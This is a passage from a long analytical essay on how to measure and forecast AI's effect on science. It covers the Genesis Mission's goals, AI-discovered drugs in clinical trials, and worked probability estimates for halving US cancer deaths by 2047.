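| Welfare, such as longer lives or lower bills | Only rough estimates | Benefits take even longer, and other causes affect them |

Suppose a laboratory publishes 100 papers a year, ten of them useful. If AI helps it publish 200 on the same budget, but still only ten are useful, it has doubled its productivity in papers without making more discoveries. A laboratory could also double either measure by producing the same output with half the money. And a goal of doubling "productivity and impact" might mean two separate doublings or one.

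Welfare per dollar is closest to what the public would care about, but nobody could measure it properly by the deadline. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that public research took 8 to 15 years to clearly raise national productivity. Research the mission funds in 2030 might therefore show its full value between 2038 and 2045.

The difficulty of meeting a goal also depends on the existing trend. *The Genesis Mission*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes research productivity as stalled, with spending and the number of researchers rising faster than breakthroughs. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that American research productivity halves about every 13 years. They measured it as growth in the economy's productivity divided by the effective number of researchers. If that decline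 continued, productivity in 2035 would be about 59 per cent of its 2025 level. Doubling the 2025 level by then would mean reaching 3.4 times the level expected from the trend. The same promise would be much easier to keep if productivity were measured by the number of papers, which has been rising for decades.

The department has to report to the President every year on the platform, its users, scientific advances, publications, prototypes and partnerships. The first report was due by 24 November 2026. Trump's order doesn't require a productivity baseline or specify what result would count as failure. According to Nextgov, the measurable outcomes are "myriad", with AI models tailored to science among the most important. With so many measures, a few are likely to double regardless of what the mission does.

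CSIS expects AI to speed up discovery and considers institutional change the harder test. It would check whether agencies share data better, whether more universities and small firms take part, and whether managers can move money away from failing projects. It notes that nobody has settled how to define and track research output. Better data sharing would be useful, but it wouldn't show that productivity had doubled.

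Individual projects do have a test they can fail. In slides for applicants, the Department of Energy says that small first-phase projects get $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months and must provide a "quantitative assessment" of whether AI gives them an advantage. Officials then decide whether a team may compete for a second-phase award of $6 million to $15 million. This is a sensible way to drop weak ideas early, although projects must be on course to be "transformative", a standard that leaves reviewers a lot of discretion.

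The department could use the same applications to test the whole mission. It funded about 6 per cent of the proposals, so it must have turned down many that were nearly as good. An outside team could follow the applicants just above and just below the cut-off and compare how much money and time each group needed to produce results that independent experts judged important. This would measure the effect of an award, but not the effect of the shared platform if both groups could use it.

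The department would need to choose one measure for the headline goal now and publish its 2025 value. Steady progress would bring it to about 1.4 times that value by late 2030. Anything less than double the 2025 value in November 2035 would be a failure, even if the mission had produced some very good science.

### Hours saved and experiments waiting

The best evidence so far on how AI affects working scientists comes from a survey by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu et al., September 2026) reports the answers of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. They said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and nearly half used it every day.

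Saving seven hours a week is substantial, but it is far from enough to double a scientist's output. A scientist who now does 45 hours of work in 38 could produce about 18 per cent more by working the same hours as before. Doubling output would require saving more than 22 hours. This calculation leaves out any improvement in the quality of ideas, which may matter more than time, and the tools will keep improving before 2035. However, people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them, and two of the three organisations behind the survey belong to a company that sells AI.

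The survey also suggests that the saved time won't automatically produce results. About 41 per cent of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages, such as testing and checking. The same thing happened in genetics when cheap sequencing produced more possible drug targets than companies could try.

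Some tests can be automated. CSIS describes a robot that carried out 688 experiments in eight days, more than a typical doctoral student would run in four years. One of the mission's 26 challenges is to build automated laboratories, so the department is at least working on the right bottleneck in fields such as materials science. But a robot can't do much to speed up a test that has to wait for a patient's disease to progress or for a reactor part to age.

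### One goal or 26

IFP's main criticism is that the Manhattan Project, which Trump chose as the comparison, "had one goal, not 26". The 26 challenges range from particle physics and quantum algorithms to construction permits, old nuclear records and weapons production. IFP argues that such a long list spreads money and attention thinly and makes the mission's purpose hard to explain to Congress. The first call for projects would provide about $11 million per challenge if divided equally, whereas IFP notes that some organisations estimate that bringing AI into a single new field costs hundreds of millions.

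The list has also changed. The department's slides for applicants cover 17 of the 26 challenges and add four technical topics, such as cybersecurity. Another agency within the department is handling the eight nuclear security challenges separately. The remaining challenge, on buildings, isn't among the topics.

IFP also thinks the department should decide whether its priority is the platform or the challenges. A tool for all scientists has to work across many fields and laboratories, while cleaning up nuclear waste needs particular experts, data and machines. IFP supports the mission but wants Congress to fund it only after the department has picked a handful of measurable outcomes. It warns that a broad program that fails to deliver would damage support for AI in the department for years.

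Trump's order required at least 20 challenges, so the department could not have chosen just one. Gil also defends the breadth on its merits, describing the challenges as a portfolio across energy, basic science and national security. In *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission* (Zhang, 2026), he acknowledges that some problems aren't yet suitable for AI because they lack data or need better methods. He looks for problems where a model keeps improving as it grows and gets more data, and would give the teams working on them much more computing power. There is a good case for trying many problems cheaply, since nobody knows in advance which ones will improve this way.

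One argument for combining the platform with the challenges comes from the Department of Energy's last big computing project. It produced the first American exascale computer, which can do a billion billion calculations a second, but Gil thinks the project focused too much on the computing office and too little on how physicists, chemists and biologists would use the machine. On the department's *Genesis Mission* website, officials argue that connecting computers, instruments and data across every major field will speed up discovery "from years to months". Software written for one challenge could also help with others.

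A broad range of goals seems reasonable for the small first-phase projects but much less so for the large awards that follow. The Manhattan Project tried several ways at once to make bomb material, which made sense because they all served the same goal. By contrast, success at digitising old nuclear records does little for fusion.

A long list also makes it easy to announce a success. If each of 26 independent challenges has a 20 per cent chance of being met, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8²⁶, or 99.7 per cent, even though the department should expect to miss about 21 of them. An assessor should therefore score all 26, including any that officials quietly drop. Trump's order directs the department to review and update the list every year, so the assessor will need dated copies.

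### A target for nuclear power

The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* sets numerical targets for few of its challenges. One of these is nuclear energy, where the goal is to use AI to design, license, build and run reactors with "at least 2x schedule acceleration and greater than 50% operational cost reductions". The buildings challenge is to "reduce construction timelines and costs" and make homes more affordable, but it gives no amounts, so even a tiny saving in time and money would meet it.

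But the nuclear target has no date or baseline either. The last two reactors completed in the United States, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, each took about ten years to build. Halving that gives five years, only a little faster than builders in China usually manage. American companies could get most of the way there by learning from experience and repeating one design, without much help from AI. The target is far more ambitious if the baseline is a good Chinese project.

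The cost target also covers only running costs, while most of the cost of power from a new reactor comes from building it and paying interest on the loans. If the power costs $120 per megawatt-hour, of which $30 is for running the plant, halving the running costs saves $15, or 12.5 per cent. Faster construction would save more, but the department doesn't control the builders, the utilities that order reactors or the independent regulator that licenses them.

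Numbers can also change meaning between documents. The department's challenge for the electricity grid has a target of "at least 10% improvement" in cost and reliability, but the slides for applicants describe it as an improvement of "up to 10 percent". An improvement of 1 per cent would satisfy only the wording in the slides.

### Rewriting the cleanup challenge

The department is also responsible for cleaning up after eight decades of nuclear work, including about 90 million gallons of highly radioactive waste in tanks. It estimates the liability at $540 billion. The challenge is to train an AI model on more than 30 years of operating data and speed up the work "to meet EM's 2040 vision with significant liability reduction". EM is the department's Office of Environmental Management. Nobody could say in 2040 whether a given reduction was significant, but the challenge contains enough facts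 for a better version:

*By 31 December 2040, the Department of Energy will have turned at least half of the roughly 90 million gallons of radioactive waste that it held in tanks in February 2026 into solid forms that regulators accept for disposal.*

| Element | Published challenge | Rewritten goal |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Faster cleanup and a smaller liability | Tank waste made solid and accepted for disposal |
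| Population | The department's cleanup sites in general | All the waste tanks in use in February 2026, including the most difficult |
| Date | A "2040 vision" | 31 December 2040 |
| Measure | "Significant" reduction | Share of the original waste treated, confirmed by regulators |
| Baseline | $540 billion and about 90 million gallons | About 90 million gallons awaiting treatment |

The population is a set of tanks because the people who would benefit are harder to count. The target of half is only an example. It works out to about 3 million gallons a year, and engineers at the sites would have to check whether that is possible and faster than their existing plans. An assessor would measure what AI added by comparing the result with the treatment schedule in force before the mission.

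The rewritten goal leaves out the $540 billion because that figure is an estimate of future costs. Accountants could reduce it by changing their assumptions, and officials could reduce it by relaxing the cleanup standards, before anyone had treated any waste. Volume can also be misleading, because evaporating water from a tank reduces the volume of waste but not its radioactivity. Counting the share of the original waste that has become solid avoids this problem.

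### Promises to end disease

The leaders of AI companies and the philanthropists who fund AI research have made larger promises than the department has.

| Speaker | Date | Words | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, philanthropists | September 2016 | "cure, prevent or manage all diseases" | End of the century |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | October 2024 | Progress of "the next 50-100 years" in "5-10 years" | 5 to 10 years after "powerful AI" arrives |
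| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | April 2025 | "one day maybe we can cure all disease with the help of AI" | "maybe within the next decade or so" |

Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook, and Priscilla Chan, a doctor, committed $3 billion over ten years to their goal of helping scientists cure, prevent or manage all diseases by the end of the century. The word "manage" makes the goal much easier to meet. For example, doctors have managed type 1 diabetes with insulin since the 1920s, and patients still die of it. Chan said at the launch that people would still get sick, only much less often. In November 2025 the couple said that AI might make their goal possible much sooner, which raised expectations, but they didn't set a new date.

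Hassabis shared a Nobel Prize in 2024 for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, so he speaks with some authority about biology, but he does not control clinical trials, regulators or hospitals. He made his remarks in a television interview on *60 Minutes* and hedged them twice with "maybe", which headlines tend to leave out. They are better read as a hope than as a commitment. At the recent median pace, a drug that entered human trials on the day of the interview would finish them in 2035.

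Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is more detailed and easier to test. It predicts what AI could do once it is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, and discusses obstacles such as slow experiments and clinical trials. But its timeline can be checked only if people agree on when such AI first existed, and they may never agree on a date.

For cancer, he suggests that reductions of 95 per cent or more in both new cases and deaths "seem possible". These are good measures, because finding harmless tumours through screening can't improve either. He writes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2 per cent a year for decades, but the American rate has fallen by an average of about 1.3 per cent a year since its 1991 peak. To fall by 95 per cent within ten years, it would have to drop by about 26 per cent a year, twenty times the average since the peak.

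### A British goal of 100 days

The British government's *AI for Science Strategy*, published in November 2025 with up to £137 million behind it, is narrower. Its first mission is for AI-driven science to be able, by 2030, to produce drugs ready for human trials within 100 days. This goal has a number and a date, and it concerns a single step between the laboratory and the patient. Anyone checking it will need to know when the 100 days begin, since choosing what a drug should act on can take longer than making the drug. The government should also report how many drugs its scientists attempted and how long each took, because otherwise one favourable example could be enough to meet the goal.

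The goal is technical, and since most drugs fail in trials, faster laboratory work could simply lead to more failed trials. It could also save many years, but even if British scientists cut the usual thirteen years between a genetic finding and the first human trial to 100 days, patients would still wait about eight years for approval.

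## Forecasting a benefit from AI, with a worked example

A prediction that AI will cure a disease contains several forecasts, which can come true decades apart. Two people who disagree about the final date may agree about most of the steps before it, so a forecaster should give each step its own date and probability.

| Stage | What to forecast, for a cancer drug |
|---|---|
| Capability | AI designs molecules that act on a chosen target |
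| Product | A company has a drug ready to test in people |
| Approval | The drug passes its trials and a regulator licenses it |
| Uptake | A stated share of suitable patients receive it |
| Outcome | Fewer people die of cancer |

Products can fall far short of what is technically possible even where no regulator is involved. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026), M'Hamdi and Jeong examined 1.7 million electronic components. On a typical measure of performance, only about 1.5 per cent of the components came within 25 per cent of the best available. Many buyers probably don't need the best part, or would have to redesign their equipment to use it.

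### What forecasters got wrong

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The public and superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

| Stage | Forecast | Expected | Result |
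|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Capability | Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Capability | AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics (AI researchers) | About 2054 | September 2026, not yet formally validated |
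| Uptake | Share of work tasks done with AI by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 4% | 5.7% |
| Uptake | Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Outcome | Large effects on GDP and employment by late 2026 (most forecasters) | None | None |

AI capabilities advanced faster than forecast, and this was the largest error. People also started using and paying for AI sooner than expected, but by a smaller margin. The forecast about outcomes was accurate.

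So the correction applies only partly. Todd's main mistake was doubting that AI's faster progress since 2024 would continue. Correcting it brings forward the date when AI can design a drug, but doesn't change how long doctors have to follow patients to see whether the drug works. But economic effects may lag behind capability, so their absence in 2026 is weak evidence about 2036.

Optimists did worse in a different set of forecasts. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the most prominent public predictions. Of the five it had settled by August, only one had come true, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The misses included predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their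 own scenario of very fast progress and found that AI had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to 75 per cent. A forecaster should therefore expect AI capabilities to arrive sooner than the cautious groups did, but somewhat later than company leaders say.

### From a proof to a patient

In September 2026 AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a $1 million prize, although Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. By October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems in mathematics. Once AI has produced a proof in pure mathematics, somebody only has to check it, because a proof doesn't need to be manufactured, licensed or accepted by patients.

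Mathematics also suits AI because a computer can check many proofs quickly. *AI in Drug R&D* (Shaywitz, 2026) lists three conditions under which AI does well: plenty of relevant data, a clearly specified objective, and feedback that is fast, cheap and trustworthy. Predicting protein shapes met these conditions unusually well. Most of medicine doesn't, because the final test of a treatment is a human trial that can take years and cost millions.

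AI-designed proteins are at an early stage of this process. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, reports that general-purpose models designed proteins using reasoning and code, and that laboratory tests found evidence of binding across five targets. Specialised biology models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. About 11 per cent of the designs bound their targets, according to UA.News. This rate is useful because a laboratory can test dozens of designs and keep the few that work.

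But to become a drug, a molecule that binds to a target also has to reach the right tissue, stay there long enough, leave other proteins alone, and make patients better without harming them. Shaywitz notes that public databases contain more than a million molecules known to be biologically active, while only a few thousand drugs are on the market. Adding another million molecules might not produce many more drugs.

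Diagnosis has a similar gap. In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), Microsoft AI tested a system that works through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. It diagnosed 83 per cent of very hard cases correctly, against 36 per cent for general physicians with reference materials, and 80 per cent of more typical emergency cases, against 47 per cent. These large differences make it likely that AI could help with difficult diagnoses now, but they don't show how many patients would recover as a result. Real patients forget symptoms, arrive late or skip tests, and some have diseases that doctors can name but not treat. To forecast the benefit, researchers would have to give the system to some clinics and not others, then compare what happened to the patients.

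### AI-discovered drugs in trials

No AI-discovered drug had full American approval as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. According to a cancer conference presentation cited in IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), 117 drugs developed with AI had entered human trials. Of these, 60 had completed Phase I and only eight Phase II.

Early results for AI-generated drugs were good in Phase I and ordinary in Phase II. *Redefining drug discovery* reports that 21 of the 24 that had finished Phase I by the end of 2023 succeeded, compared with a historical rate of 40 to 65 per cent. In Phase II about 40 per cent succeeded, close to the usual rate. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a plausible explanation. AI can help design molecules that are safe and behave well in the body, which is enough for Phase I, but success in Phase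 II depends on how well scientists understand the disease.

Even the Phase I advantage may partly reflect cautious choices. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an argument by Andreas Bender and colleagues that most AI programs work on familiar biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. The Phase II figure is also uncertain because so few drugs have got that far. Of eight drugs that completed Phase II, about three would succeed at a true rate of 40 per cent and about five at 60 per cent, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

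Phase II also has much more room for improvement than Phase I. According to US Food and Drug Administration figures reproduced by AIAIAI.FYI, about 70 per cent of drugs move on from Phase I and 33 per cent from Phase II. If every drug passed Phase I, 43 per cent more would reach Phase II, whereas three times as many would reach Phase III if every drug passed Phase II. In *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), Bender, Shaywitz and colleagues likewise conclude that better results around Phase II would help the most, yet much AI work concentrates on finding molecules, where data are easier to get. Santoro (2026) argues that finding molecules was never the expensive, failure-prone part of making a medicine.

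The individual drugs have had mixed results:

- **Rentosertib**, for a fatal scarring of the lungs, is the best test so far because AI proposed both the target and the molecule. In a Phase II trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres over 12 weeks at the highest dose and fell by 20 on placebo. Its maker, Insilico Medicine, registered a Phase III trial with about 320 patients in July 2026.
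- **Zasocitinib**, for psoriasis, is the closest to approval. It completely cleared the skin of 35 per cent of patients after 16 weeks, against 14 per cent for a rival, Sotyktu, and the FDA should decide by mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Its discoverers combined machine learning with physics-based simulation, so people dispute whether AI discovered it.
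- **DSP-1181**, for obsessive-compulsive disorder, was the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials, in 2020. Its developers abandoned it two years later.
- **VRG50635**, for the nerve disease ALS, failed in an early trial, and the blood marker that it should have lowered went up instead.

Approval won't guarantee wide use either. When Sotyktu launched in 2022, its maker expected it to become a blockbuster, which usually means sales of at least $1 billion a year. Its worldwide sales in 2025 were $291 million. Zasocitinib works better and may sell better, but a forecaster should still predict its approval and its use separately.

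Company leaders have also predicted the product stage too early. Demis Hassabis first said that Isomorphic Labs, the drug company that grew out of Google DeepMind, would have drugs in trials by the end of 2025, then moved the date to the end of 2026. IntuitionLabs found no sign by July 2026 that Isomorphic had treated a patient.

### How much time faster discovery saves

Suppose that discovery takes d years, and that trials and review take r years. If AI makes discovery k times faster and the rest m times faster, the total is

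T = d/k + r/m

If discovery takes 3 years and trials and review take 7, making discovery ten times faster cuts the total from 10 years to 7.3. Also halving the time for trials and review cuts it to 3.8. These figures are illustrative, and other starting durations give different savings.

| Years for discovery + later steps | Total now | Discovery ten times faster | Later steps also twice as fast |
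|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + 7 | 10 | 7.3 | 3.8 |
| 6 + 6 | 12 | 6.6 | 3.6 |
| 13 + 8 (average for drugs that began with a genetic finding) | 21 | 9.3 | 5.3 |
| 4.5 + 10.8 (a cancer drug, trials only) | 15.3 | 11.3 | 5.9 |

The trial time in the last row comes from *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*. The 4.5 years is an industry average that IntuitionLabs cites for exploratory research. DSP-1181 needed less than one year for that stage, so its developers were at least 4.5 times as fast as usual. At that speed, the first row's total would be 7.7 years, only about four months longer than with tenfold faster discovery, so speeding up discovery further hardly changes the date once it is already several times faster.

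The formula applies to a drug that succeeds at the first attempt. If a company's first drug fails after five years of trials and the company starts again and succeeds, the total is 3 + 5 + 3 + 7, or 18 years. Tenfold faster discovery would reduce this to 12.6 years. Choosing the right target the first time would save more time, reducing the total to 10 years even with discovery at its old speed.

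Trials will be harder to speed up. AI can help find suitable patients, choose hospitals and draft documents for regulators. *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) quotes the investor Bijan Salehizadeh, who fears that AI will mostly do the easy paperwork and leave the hard work of enrolling patients at hundreds of sites. Doctors could also shorten some trials by using an early sign that reliably predicts the final result, such as a change in the blood. But researchers need years of data to show that such a sign is reliable, and a company that pays for this work also helps its competitors. Shaywitz therefore sees a role for public funders and disease charities.

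### Amodei against Narayanan and Kapoor

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei predicts that AI could bring decades of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. His prediction depends on AI inventing new research tools as well as designing molecules faster. He argues that a few broadly useful tools, such as gene editing and cheap sequencing, have driven much of the progress in biology. Small groups of talented people invented many of them, often years after they had become possible. If so, a vast number of very capable AI systems could find such tools perhaps ten times as fast.

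He accepts that trials are slow but thinks this is partly because most new drugs help only a little. The number of patients needed to detect an effect is roughly inversely proportional to the square of its size, so a drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many patients. Covid-19 vaccines, which worked very well, passed through trials in months.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect slower change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they distinguish between improving AI methods, building useful applications and adopting those applications. People and organisations have to change how they work, and that takes time however quickly the methods improve. Factory owners needed decades to benefit fully from electricity because they had to redesign their factories around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to be especially cautious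 where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

Evidence from 2026 supports each side at different stages. AI's results in mathematics make Amodei's premise about capability much more plausible than it was in 2024. The lack of large economic effects and the ordinary Phase II results favour Narayanan and Kapoor. However, the drugs that have finished Phase II came from much older AI. A drug designed by a 2026 model could not have completed Phase II yet, so these results are weak evidence about what current models can do.

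The fast growth in AI revenue weakens a simple version of the argument that adoption is slow, since people evidently do buy useful software quickly. Adoption is also less of an obstacle to some medical uses than to others. A hospital has to change its routines to use a diagnostic system, but a doctor can prescribe an AI-designed pill like any other. For drugs, the dispute is mainly about whether AI can raise the success rate in Phase II and whether trials can become shorter. Narayanan and Kapoor are more likely to be right about health outcomes over the next ten years, because most drugs that could reach many patients by then are already in development. Their advantage is much smaller over twenty years.

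### Halving cancer deaths by 2047

The 2022 Cancer Moonshot is a good goal to practise on, because it has a date, a measure and a known trend. Issues' *Measuring Moonshots* (2022) gives its aim as cutting the death rate by at least 50 per cent over 25 years, which leaves the baseline year open. A forecaster has to settle that before giving a probability:

*The goal is met if the age-adjusted death rate from all cancers in the United States in 2047 is no more than half the 2022 rate, using final federal figures and the same standard population for both years. If nobody has published comparable figures by the end of 2049, the forecast is void.*

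Under this rule the target is about 71 deaths per 100,000 people, which requires an average fall of 2.7 per cent a year. If the rate keeps falling at its average pace since 1991, 1.3 per cent a year, the rest of the task gets harder. By 2032 the share of the 2022 rate remaining would be 0.987¹⁰, or about 0.88. The yearly fall needed over the next 15 years is then

1 − (0.5 ÷ 0.987¹⁰)^(1/15) ≈ 3.7%

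| Year the faster fall begins | Death rate that year | Yearly fall needed until 2047 |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 133 | 3.1% |
| 2032 | 125 | 3.7% |
| 2037 | 117 | 4.8% |
| 2042 | 110 | 8.3% |

Such a fall has little precedent. In one of the great successes, American men's death rate from prostate cancer fell by about 3 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015. The Moonshot needs a faster fall for 15 years, across all cancers combined. Progress against one cancer won't be enough. *Cancer statistics, 2026* projects that lung cancer will kill more Americans this year than bowel and pancreatic cancer combined, but it causes only about a fifth of all cancer deaths, so even a complete cure for it would leave the country well short of halving the cancer death rate.

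If AI speeds up only discovery, a cancer drug started in 2027 would finish its trials in about 2038, and mortality would then have to fall by more than 5 per cent a year. If trials also took half as long, the drug would finish them in about 2033, and mortality would then have to fall by 3.8 per cent a year. Prevention, earlier detection and better use of existing drugs could help sooner.

These considerations suggest four scenarios. The probabilities are judgements, informed by the record of earlier cancer goals. Three of those goals had deadlines that required falls of more than 2 per cent a year, and all three failed.

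| Scenario by the mid-2030s | Probability | Chance of meeting the goal | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI finds molecules faster, but Phase II success stays near 40% | 40% | 3% | 1.2% |
| Phase II success reaches 60% or more, but trials take as long as now | 30% | 10% | 3.0% |
| Phase II success reaches 60% or more, and trials take half as long | 20% | 50% | 10.0% |
| Phase II success doesn't improve, and cuts to research or health insurance slow progress | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
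| Total | 100% | | About 14% |

The overall chance is about one in seven, and most of it comes from the third scenario. Even in that scenario the chance is only 50 per cent, because insurers might refuse to pay, some cancers might resist every new drug, and many people who will die of cancer before 2047 will be diagnosed too late to benefit.

Someone persuaded by Amodei might put the four scenarios at 10, 20, 65 and 5 per cent, which raises the total to about 35 per cent. Someone closer to Narayanan and Kapoor might choose 60, 25, 5 and 10 per cent and get about 7 per cent. Neither set of probabilities comes from their writing. Amodei would probably also raise the 50 per cent, since he thinks a 95 per cent fall in cancer deaths is possible.

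### Why the steps can't simply be multiplied

The third scenario, in which Phase II success improves and trials take half as long, has a 20 per cent chance. The table implies a 50 per cent chance that Phase II success improves. If it does, trials have perhaps a 40 per cent chance of taking half as long, because trials of drugs with larger effects need fewer patients. If it doesn't, the chance is perhaps 10 per cent. The overall chance that trials take half as long is therefore 25 per cent.

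A forecaster who treats the two events as independent multiplies 50 by 25 per cent and gets 12.5 per cent. The correct calculation uses the chance of shorter trials given better drugs:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) = 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%

The error grows with the number of steps. If five steps each have a 50 per cent chance of success, the chance that all five succeed is about 3 per cent if they are independent, but 50 per cent if they all succeed or fail together. A forecaster can make almost any goal look hopeless by dividing it into enough steps and treating them as independent.

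Success at one step can also hinder the next. If AI produces far more candidate drugs than hospitals can test, drugs may wait longer for trials. Multiplying the FDA's pass rates for each phase is still valid, because each rate is a share of the drugs that passed the previous phase.

### Early signs

A forecast for 2047 is more useful if it changes as evidence arrives. By about 2032, several results should help show which scenario is happening.

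| Sign | How to respond |
|---|---|
| Phase II success of AI-discovered drugs, once at least 50 have finished | Near 60% makes the second and third scenarios more likely, near 40% the first |
| Median length of clinical development, 10 years in 2025 | A fall to about 7 years by 2032 makes the third scenario more likely |
| Rentosertib's Phase III result | A success deserves a small rise, since it is one drug for a different disease |
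| FDA decision on zasocitinib in March 2027 | Hardly any change, since the trial results are known and AI's role is disputed |
| Cancer death rate from 2027 to 2031 | An average fall of 2.5% a year deserves a large rise, and 1.3% only a small cut |
| Federal spending on cancer research and health insurance | Deep cuts make the fourth scenario more likely |

If the Phase II success rate clearly hasn't improved by the mid-2030s, the chance of meeting the goal drops to about 3 per cent. If it has improved and trials take half as long, the chance rises to 50 per cent.

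News about individual cancer drugs should usually change the forecast very little. Moderna and Merck have announced that their melanoma treatment, which uses AI to choose targets in each patient's tumour, met its goals for delaying the cancer's return and spread in a Phase III trial. That is a success for AI in medicine, but melanoma causes a small share of cancer deaths. Gardner (2026) reports in *Summit shares rebound with frontline lung cancer data* that the drug ivonescimab, given with chemotherapy, kept lung cancer from progressing for longer than the standard drug did. Lung cancer is common enough for a better treatment to affect the national death rate, but the trial has not yet shown that patients live longer.
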